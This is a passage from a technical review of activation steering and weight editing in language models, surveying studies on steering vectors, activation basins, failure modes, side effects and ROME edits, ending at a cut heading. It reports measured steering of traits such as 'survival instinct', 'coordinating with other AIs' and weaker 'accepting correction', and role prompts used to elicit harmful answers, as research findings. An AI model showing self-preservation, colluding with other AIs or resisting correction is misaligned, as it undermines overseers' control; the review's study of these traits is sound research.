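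*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs of texts. The texts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour, on 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | s = −1 | Unsteered | s = +1 |
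|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The probability of every behaviour except sycophancy rose with steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues chose which layer to steer by its effect on held-out questions, which may have inflated the numbers somewhat. Steering hardly changed MMLU scores, but stronger steering made free-form answers worse.

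### Persona vectors and larger models

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the method to character traits and called the results persona vectors. The model itself writes the two sets of texts, one when instructed to show the trait and the other when instructed to avoid it.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made steering vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. In Qwen3-8B, raising the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 increased the rating by an average of 21 points for general traits such as exaggeration and sarcasm, but by only 4 points for traits such as resourcefulness, which the model already showed strongly without steering. In gpt-oss-20b, the average gains were 11 and 2 points, respectively.

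These results are averages over several layers, so steering at the best layer would work better. But Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, and gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it rated its own answers.

Persona vectors can also suppress traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both traits fell from between 4% and 34% without steering to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they steered Llama 3.1 8B away from hallucination, which lowered it to 40% at the highest strength. Each result comes from a single run.

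If the layers responded linearly, adding two vectors would add their effects. *PERSONA* (2026) reports something close to this for personality questionnaires. Scores rose linearly as the strength increased from −1 to 2 for all but one vector, and adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both traits. Zeng and colleagues found limits at higher strengths. They tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at strength 2.5. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both were much weaker than when each was steered alone.

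The results for the largest models come from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They subtracted the average activation of a model playing various characters from its average activation as an ordinary assistant. They then used this direction v to keep the model in its usual role, by applying the following rule to each activation h:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the activation measures 3 along v, the rule adds 2. If the activation measures 7, the rule does nothing. The rule responds to the current activation, like the feedback controllers in the previous section.

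Lu and colleagues tested the rule on prompts that use a role to elicit harmful answers. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. It helped only when they applied it to several layers at once, and it worked best on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Later layers may have undone a correction made at a single layer, or they may have pushed the activation away from the assistant direction independently of the correction.

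### Predicting how far behaviour will shift

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula to the effect of steering. They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a certain statement, and they varied both the steering strength s and the number N of example answers in the prompt. If p is the average probability of the answer that fits the target personality, their formula is

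ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · s + b + c · N^k

where a, b, c and k are fitted constants. The left side is the log-odds, and steering shifts it by the same amount per unit of strength wherever it starts.

If a = 1.5, b = −3 and the prompt contains no examples, the probability of the behaviour is 5%, 18%, 50% and 82% at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3. The behaviour becomes likely rather suddenly even though the log-odds increase steadily, so an abrupt change in behaviour is not in itself a sign of chaos.

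Examples in the prompt can replace some of the steering. If c and k are both 0.5, the model needs 36 examples to reach 50% without steering and 9 at steering strength 1. Bigelow and colleagues predicted such crossover points for five personalities, and their predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.97. For strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98.

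The formula fails at large steering strengths, and it describes averages better than individual answers. Steering also had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Where steering worked, the researchers needed only a few constants to predict its average effect at strengths they had not used for fitting.

Researchers can also predict which concepts will respond to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 between a score computed in advance and the measured effect of steering. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and hardly respond. But in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.83 or higher without these concepts.

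### Circles through activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of steering in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They turned an activation x through an angle θ towards a direction u of length one and at right angles to x, keeping its length fixed:

γ(θ) = |x| · (cos θ · x/|x| + sin θ · u)

γ(θ) traces a circle as θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. Finlayson and colleagues ran the points of this circle through a few layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. They call a region where the output moves slowly a basin. In a basin, the layers leave neighbouring points closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle.

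In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B, real activations lay in basins, with the fastest movement at about 90 degrees to either side. On a circle through two real activations, a zone of fast movement usually separated them. Pairs of artificial activations tended to share a single basin, even when they had the same mean and covariance as real ones. The barrier between the two activations was higher in a real pair than in an artificial one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

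Real activations also grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while artificial ones often shrank. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at a rate similar to the real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this change as error correction.

The word "basin" suggests more attraction than these measurements show, because a region where the layers stretch differences threefold would count as a basin if they stretched them tenfold nearby. Many of the experiments also removed all the preceding text except a start marker, so they provide little evidence about attention's role.

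### Moving from one basin to another

If activations lie in basins, a steering vector may work by moving them across the barrier between basins. Finlayson and colleagues examined this in Llama 3 8B Instruct, along the direction that separates refusing from complying. Activations from compliant answers lay in one basin and those from refusals in another. When the researchers moved only the activation of the answer's first token into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" The activations of later tokens mostly stayed there without further steering.

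Here the sensitivity of generated text helps the engineer. Changing one token leads the model to start refusing, and the text it has already written makes it continue. But this is a single example, and the intervention was stronger than the one usually applied at every token.

A larger test steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. The vector was the difference between average activations at layer 16 for English and Chinese Wikipedia articles. Finlayson and colleagues added it to 10,000 activations from English text and looked at the next token the model would choose under greedy decoding. They compared four ways of setting the strength:

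- **Untuned.** Add the difference between the averages as it is.
- **Tuned.** Use the one strength that worked best on 1,000 other activations.
- **Adapted.** For each token, choose the strength that moves the activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. If the activation already appears to be in the Chinese basin, add nothing.
- **Best possible.** Try many strengths for each token and keep the one that works best. This only serves as a limit, because it uses the result to choose the strength.

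| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adapted | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Steering sometimes failed even at the best possible strength, mainly where the model was in the middle of an English word.

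On Wikipedia, one tuned strength closes 47% of the gap between the untuned and the best possible error rate, and adapting the strength closes 52%. On other web text, the figures are 71% and 82%. The position of the basin therefore helps determine how strongly to steer, especially on text unlike that used for tuning. But a fixed strength achieves most of the improvement, so an engineer can steer reasonably well without knowing the local geometry.

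The test also doesn't prove that basins are the reason for the improvement, because it doesn't include a simpler rule that adapts to each token, such as rotating every activation by the same angle. And it scored single next tokens, not whole Chinese texts.

A small experiment with literary prose fits the idea of unequal basins. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used steering to move between descriptions of calm and stormy seas, and found it easier to move from calm to stormy than back. This could mean that the stormy region is larger or has a higher barrier around it, though nobody measured either.

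### What a consistent average effect rules out

If steering vectors acted like a small change to x in the iterated chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x), their effects would nearly cancel over many prompts. For example, if a vector randomly raised or lowered a score by 10 points on each prompt, the average change over 1,000 prompts would typically be about 0.3 points in size.

The consistent shifts in these experiments are far larger than that, so the sign of the effect can't be random. It can still be wrong on a minority of prompts. If a vector adds 10 points on 80% of prompts and subtracts 10 on the rest, the average effect is still a gain of 6 points. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites cases where a vector has the opposite of its intended effect, which the next section covers.

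A model's average behavior can be predictable even when its exact wording isn't, as with climate and weather. Bigelow and colleagues forecast the probability of an answer, and Lu and colleagues measured the share of answers that were harmful. Neither group needed to predict the model's exact words.

### Why the vectors have to be so large

Effective steering vectors are often a substantial fraction of the length of the residual stream vector they are added to. If the layers greatly amplified every small change, a tiny steering vector would be enough. In the experiment with sea descriptions, strengths ranged from 5% to 50% of the residual stream vector's length, and steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths.

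*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared successful steering vectors with the activation changes that occur naturally when the prompt calls for a different answer. The vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of replacing the activations at all layers. Shrinking the vectors to the length of the natural change reduced these figures to 0.7% and 1.7%.

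A low but fairly steady gain explains the drop for Qwen without the threshold that an activation plateau would produce. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, shrinking the vector 77-fold would reduce its effect from 54% to 0.7%, which matches the measured value. For Llama, proportionality would predict 3.2%, about twice the measured value, so Llama shows at most a mild threshold.

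Either way, these vectors did not grow uncontrollably on their way to the output. The gain may be low because later layers cancel part of the vector, as in the correction between adjacent layers. The vector may also miss the directions to which the layers are most sensitive, or the answer may depend on information that enters at other layers. In the same experiment, replacing the activation with the one from the target prompt had almost no effect when done only at the steered layer, but changed every answer when done at all layers.

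Normalization is another reason. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that it discards the length of the residual stream, so a vector's effect depends on how far it turns the stream. A vector at right angles to the stream turns it by about 6 degrees if it is 10% as long as the stream, 27 degrees if it is 50% as long, and 40 degrees if it is 84% as long. Random rotations began to matter in GPT-2 small at roughly 40 degrees.

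Part of a large steering vector may be unnecessary. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, steered one attention head in Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions. The model answered 70.5% correctly without steering, 73.7% when they steered all 128 numbers in the head's output, and 74.5% when they steered only one. They picked that one after trying 32 of the numbers, so luck may account for some of the difference. Across several models and tasks, their full method, which changes at most 100 numbers, also beat methods that change whole vectors.

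### The usable range

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B more strongly brought out the target concept more, but eventually reduced fluency and the ability to follow instructions. Moderate strengths gave the best balance. This pattern was clearest for broad targets, while more specific ones gave smaller and less consistent gains.

Steering can damage accuracy as well as style. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared the coherence of each answer with its accuracy. The correlation was about 0.30 in both models. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent.

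Too much steering strength can also change the kind of behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B slightly away from its assistant role, it presented itself as the character in the prompt and invented a birthplace. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, which an engineer would not have predicted by extrapolating from small strengths.

The upper limit on safe steering strength depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared strong disturbances that changed the length and angle of the residual stream by nearly the same amounts. One made the model fill its text with talk of strategy, while another made it produce only placeholder text.

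### What the experiments have not tested

The largest gap in the evidence is on long generations. The most precise forecasts are for a single token or a yes-or-no answer, and many of the other tests use short responses. If a small bias in each answer carried over to the next, steering that looked accurate at first could drift far from its target.

Lu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether deviations accumulate over a conversation. In unsteered conversations of up to 15 turns, a model's position along the assistant direction depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation, rather than on its previous position. This suggests that deviations don't simply accumulate inside the model. They could still build up through the user, whose next message depends on the model's last reply. Models did drift away from the assistant role in conversations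 about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

Rare side effects are also hard to exclude. If a harmful behaviour never appears in 1,100 test prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.27% (at 95% confidence), or about 2,700 cases per million requests.

Even common side effects can go unnoticed if nobody tests for them. Tang and colleagues studied a related method that adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, a hallucination vector happened to improve safety, reducing the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. Hallucination itself fell much less, to 77%, and scores for coherence and MMLU barely changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a sycophancy vector raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8% to 12%.

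Results at different model sizes don't yet show a clear trend. *Persona Matters* (2026) found that steering a model's personality shifted answer quality, scored from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. Larger models may be less prone to side effects, or the same nominal strength may have been a weaker intervention in the larger model. In the Pythia models, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that the average effect of steering more than tripled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but had levelled off by 2.8 billion. We can't infer from either result how well steering would work in models much larger than 70 billion parameters.

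## When steering fails, is sensitivity the cause?

On present evidence, sensitivity is mostly not the cause when steering fails. Steering vectors push some prompts the wrong way, garble the text at high strength, harm unrelated abilities and often do worse than a plain instruction in the prompt. Most of these failures follow patterns that researchers can measure and partly predict. Simpler causes explain those patterns better than layers that amplify small differences erratically, although such layers could cause all of these failures.

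### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| The direction is poorly estimated | More or better training examples repair the vector |
| The concept is not one direction | More examples don't help, and the training examples point in different directions |
| The strength is wrong | The same vector works at another strength |
| Later layers cancel the vector | The effect fades or reverses in a consistent way |
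| The layers amplify small differences | The effect changes sign between almost identical prompts or vectors, and forecasts fail |

Steering can fail for several reasons at once. Amplification is one of them only if the gain varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, because a large but steady gain makes steering easier.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to examine how steering effects vary between individual inputs. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, it measured how the gap between the logits of the two answers changed as the steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. For several behaviours, the gap moved in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

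Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering Llama 2 7B Chat shifted its answers the wrong way on about a third of questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 behaviours. For the six behaviours that responded best, depending on how the training prompts were written, the average shift was 2.1 to 3.2 logits and answers shifted the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. For the six that responded worst, answers shifted the wrong way on about half of the questions.

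A vector that had nothing to do with the behaviour would produce a reversal rate of 50%, so a rate that high doesn't show that steering is erratic. If the effects follow a bell curve, the rate depends only on the ratio of the average effect to the standard deviation. The average is about 1.9 standard deviations above zero at a reversal rate of 3%, 0.44 above at 33%, and exactly zero at 50%. We therefore can't tell from the rate alone why the effects vary.

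Some of the variation comes from the answer labels. Suppose a vector raises the matching answer by 1 logit relative to the other, but also raises "B" by 1.5 logits relative to "A". The total effect is +2.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. If each is the matching answer in half of the questions, the average effect is +1, but half of the questions move the wrong way even though the network hasn't amplified anything. Tan and colleagues found such biases even though they had balanced the labels in the training examples. The labels explained a large part of the variation for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

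Poor estimation of the steering vectors probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Braun and colleagues made each vector from 250 pairs of examples, and a vector made from only 150 usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding an instruction or five sample answers. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour differed greatly, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none of the seven clearly worked best, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer whichever was used.

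The data fit better with the idea that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction. Suppose two pairs of examples give the activation differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Each has a cosine of 0.98 with their average, (1, 0). If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is the same, but the cosines are only 0.32. The average is just as exact in the second case, but it describes neither example well. Braun and colleagues found that higher cosines went with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better where the vector's direction clearly separated the activations of matching and non-matching answers.

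Tan and colleagues measured the average effects of steering in Llama and Qwen and found a rank correlation of 0.77 across behaviours. They conclude that success depends mostly on the set of questions, not on the model. Erratic amplification would be unlikely to make two networks with different weights fail on the same behaviours.

The effect on a single question is harder to forecast. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that a question that responded well to a vector from one kind of training prompt often responded poorly to a vector from another, and the effects of some pairs of vectors were negatively correlated across questions. These results don't show sensitivity to small perturbations, because the vectors pointed in quite different directions. A better test would steer the same question with two vectors whose cosine similarity is 0.99 and check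 whether the effect changes sign. Without such a test, amplification remains a possible cause of some of the unexplained variation.

Other reversals are regular. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that indicate a concept's presence but suppress the concept when an experimenter adds them. The effect changes steadily with the strength of the steering, so the experimenter can correct it by subtracting the direction. Later layers might cause such a reversal by overcorrecting. If they respond to a push of 1 with a push of −1.5, the net effect is −0.5.

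Steering vectors also have to work on prompts unlike those used to make them. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the average effects still correlated with the original effects, at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback for control, because engineers often want behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

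### Too weak, then too strong

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of steering attempts. It steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using two kinds of vector and many strengths. A language model sorted the 1.4 million answers into those that lacked the concept, those that showed it and answered the prompt coherently, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently.

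Only 11% to 23% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These figures include attempts at strengths that were far too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better. As strength increased, the share of answers without the concept steadily fell and the share of incoherent answers steadily rose. Successes were most common at intermediate strengths.

This is what we would expect if the wrong strength caused many of the failures. The best strength varied considerably between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, the answers went from too weakly steered to incoherent within a narrow range of strengths, which could happen at the edge of an activation plateau. Simple features of form, such as emojis or capital letters, were harder to produce (7% to 15% success) than habits such as asking a clarifying question (13% to 30%), so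 the vectors probably captured form less well.

The smooth curves are weaker evidence against erratic amplification than they seem, because the average over many prompts could be smooth even if each prompt switched irregularly between success and failure as the steering strength rose. Forecasting single answers is a stricter test because it doesn't average over prompts.

### Forecasting the outcome from the first tokens

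Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to make such forecasts. It works in three steps:

1. Let the steered model write the first six tokens of its answer.
2. Run the same text through the unsteered model and compare the hidden states of the two runs at several layers.
3. Use these comparisons to predict whether the full answer will be too weak, successful or incoherent.

They scored the forecasts with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights each outcome equally. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores no more than about 0.33. For vectors made from differences of averages, the classifier scored about 0.8 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.72 on new concepts. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of the incoherent answers, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as too weak.

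The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information the classifier used. The direction in which steering had moved the hidden states mattered more than the distance. Whether steering works seems to be largely settled early on, because if it depended on tiny differences that grew over the whole answer, the first two tokens would be poor predictors of it. A flipped token may still make the exact wording unpredictable.

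The classifier may succeed partly because it receives the steering strength as an input and can also infer it from the hidden states. Strength alone would help it identify many incoherent answers. It also works only after the steered model has started generating text, so it can't replace a forecast made before the intervention. But it is useful for finding a good strength. By using it to rank the candidate strengths and trying up to 20 of them, Fan and colleagues reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating only about 11% as many tokens.

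### Crowded directions need less force

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) made forecasts without running the model. They steered with individual features, which are directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For each feature, they found the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points, and compared it with how crowded the feature was, measured as its average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary.

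In Gemma 2 and Llama, crowded features usually needed less strength, which gives a negative correlation. The table covers only features that reached the target:

| Model | Depth of the steered layer | Rank correlation | Features that never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85% | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | −0.13, not significant | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | −0.55 | 3% |
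| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | −0.22 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | about 0 | 13% |

This is probably because adding a vector of length 5 along one feature also adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 along a neighbour whose cosine with it is 0.2. If the neighbours also promote refusal, they all contribute to the effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

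The forecast ranks features but does little to predict how much strength each one needs. A regression on the crowding measures explained almost none of the variation in strength, partly because Khan and colleagues tested only eight strengths and most features in the 2B model needed 2, 3 or 5. Even the best correlation, −0.55, accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. In Qwen, crowding somewhat predicted which features would respond at all, but there the crowded ones were less likely to respond.

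The forecast failed at 92% depth and was weaker at 86% than at 48%. At 92%, the text often became incoherent because the researchers scaled the vectors to the norm of the residual stream, which was about 2.5 times as large there as at 85%. The tested strengths may have been too far apart. At 86%, many features needed more strength than the researchers had allowed. These results don't suggest that erratic amplification caused the problems, since a vector added near the end has few layers left to amplify it.

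### Why a prompt often works better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in Gemma 2. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one has a large effect. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features was not competitive.

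Later studies improved the results without changing the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, chose sparse-autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output as well as the inputs that activate them. This nearly tripled the features' steering scores in Gemma-2-9B. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name features and set each one's strength separately, which brought the scores close to those of LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning.

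Both improvements came from better directions or strengths, while the layers that process the vector stayed the same. If those layers had amplified small differences erratically, choosing another direction should not have helped so consistently. The original failure therefore seems to have come largely from poorly chosen vectors. Prompts pass through the same layers, but they change the activations of many tokens at every layer, which a single fixed vector can't fully imitate.

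*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tries to imitate prompting more closely by learning from a prompt's effects how strongly to steer each token. Its best version scored higher than prompting on *AxBench* in both the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. The gain came from answers that expressed the concepts more clearly, but in the 2B model the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

A broader test also favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models, using 15 measures that include mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and truthfulness. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. In the 9B model, a version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered the normalized side-effect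 measures by an average of 0.12.

The two results are compatible because *AxBench* counts only relevance and fluency as side effects. Both studies used 2024 models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the ranking may differ for current models. Steering also keeps one practical advantage because the engineer can adjust its strength continuously.

### Damage to other abilities

Yang and colleagues found that as steering strength increased, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. On prompts in languages not used to make the vectors, steering often still produced the concept, but relevance and fluency suffered more. The gradual growth in side effects is consistent with a vector that is too strong or that points partly along unrelated features. If the network instead amplified small changes erratically, serious side effects could appear even at low strengths and would not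 necessarily worsen steadily.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turned the idea of overlapping features into a formula. If steering moves an activation from h to x, the collateral damage is

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text, so the penalty on a shift is larger along directions in which activations are usually large. Suppose activations have a mean square of 9 along one coordinate and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. The penalty on a shift of length 1 is then 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second.

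COAST keeps the activation's length fixed and rotates it until it makes a chosen angle with the steering vector. If an activation had only three numbers, the points meeting both conditions would form a circle, like a line of latitude on a globe. A simple rotation goes to the nearest point on that circle, while COAST searches for the point with the smallest side effects.

In Gemma-2-9B, the usual method of adding a steering vector changed the target behaviour in 30% to 40% of cases, but lowered accuracy on general tests by 10% to 20%. COAST preserved up to 20% more accuracy at the same success rate. Most of this improvement seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, because simple rotation, which also does this, did almost as well. The accuracy of COAST and simple rotation, averaged over all steering strengths, differed by less than 0.4 percentage points in each of four models.

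In Qwen2.5-14B, the damage formula also had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six tests. The comparison covers many steering strengths, and a stronger vector both increases the measured damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the vector's size would have a similar correlation. Although the formula does not include how later layers respond, its correlation with accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that amplification plays little part in the damage.

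### Models that return to the topic

A steering vector can also fail because the model corrects its own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability. At every token a model wrote, they added a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject, such as body positions. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100.

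Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began again while the steering vector was still active. It restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and the three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters). Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed models that returned to the topic without saying so.

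The researchers found 26 internal features whose activity differed between answers that matched their prompts and answers paired with the wrong prompts. These features were 4.4 times as active while the model was off topic as in answers without a restart. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features of similar activity did not reduce it. On a separate set of prompts, the reduction was 30% to 45%. The features therefore contribute to self-correction, but much of it remains when they are set to zero.

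Off-topic text alone can prompt a model to correct itself, without the model detecting a steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a comparable test with steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts helped. The vector thus makes recovery harder.

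Another experiment tested whether the text after a restart keeps the steered model on topic just because that text is relevant. The model's writing scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier answer to build on, 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after its own restarts. Relevant context therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that resists the vector.

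Self-correction is closer to feedback than to chaos, because the text moves back towards the original topic instead of further away. It makes control harder when the engineer wants the steering to last. Self-correction also depends on the steering strength, because a weak vector leaves nothing to correct and a very strong one makes the text too incoherent for the model to recover. An instruction can make self-correction more common. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

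## Do edits to a model's weights stay contained?

A single well-made edit to a model's weights usually changes the intended fact and leaves most others alone, though it can also change closely similar ones. Thousands of edits to the same model can ruin its general abilities. This damage seems to come mostly from the edits adding up to a large change in the weights, rather than from the network amplifying small ones.

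### Writing one fact into one matrix

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes W, the second of the two weight matrices in one layer's MLP, and treats W as a memory. The first half of the MLP turns a token's vector into a key k. W then maps k to a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

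Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME takes three steps:

1. Put various short random texts before the name "Space Needle", run the model on each, and average the keys at the name's last token. Call the average k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
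3. Change W so that it maps k* to v* while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W' = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so it records the directions in which keys are usually large. The update has rank one, which means that it shifts every output along the same vector, v* − Wk*. For any other key k, the shift is that vector multiplied by

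f(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This factor is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Take a two-dimensional case where W is the identity matrix, k* is (1, 1) and v* is (1, 3). The edit has to add (0, 2). If keys have a mean square of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, f(k) is 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 0.9 times the second. The edited matrix is

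W' = [[1, 0], [0.2, 2.8]]

The edited weights map (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. The output for (1, 0) shifts by 0.2, the output for (0, 1) shifts by 1.8, and the output for (9, −1) doesn't change. The formula puts most of the change on the second coordinate, where keys are usually small. Ignoring C would weight both coordinates at 0.5 and raise the average squared disturbance from 3.6 to 10.

### How an edit differs from a steering vector

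A weight edit acts at every token of every text, with a strength f(k) that depends on the token's key k, whereas a steering vector acts only where and when the engineer adds it.

The search for v* runs the layers after the edited one, so it accounts for how they respond to the intended change. This helps explain why ROME produces the new answer so reliably. In GPT-2 XL, it did so for 99.8% of 10,000 test questions. But the search doesn't account for how the later layers respond to the small shifts at other tokens.

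These small shifts can add up over many edits even if no layer amplifies them, so edits that are harmless alone may do harm in a long series. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 numbers, so if they pointed in random directions, one edit would typically leak about 0.8% of its shift into an unrelated key. After 10,000 edits with unrelated shifts, the leaks would add up to about 84% of one full edit. Real keys aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

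### When one edit breaks the model

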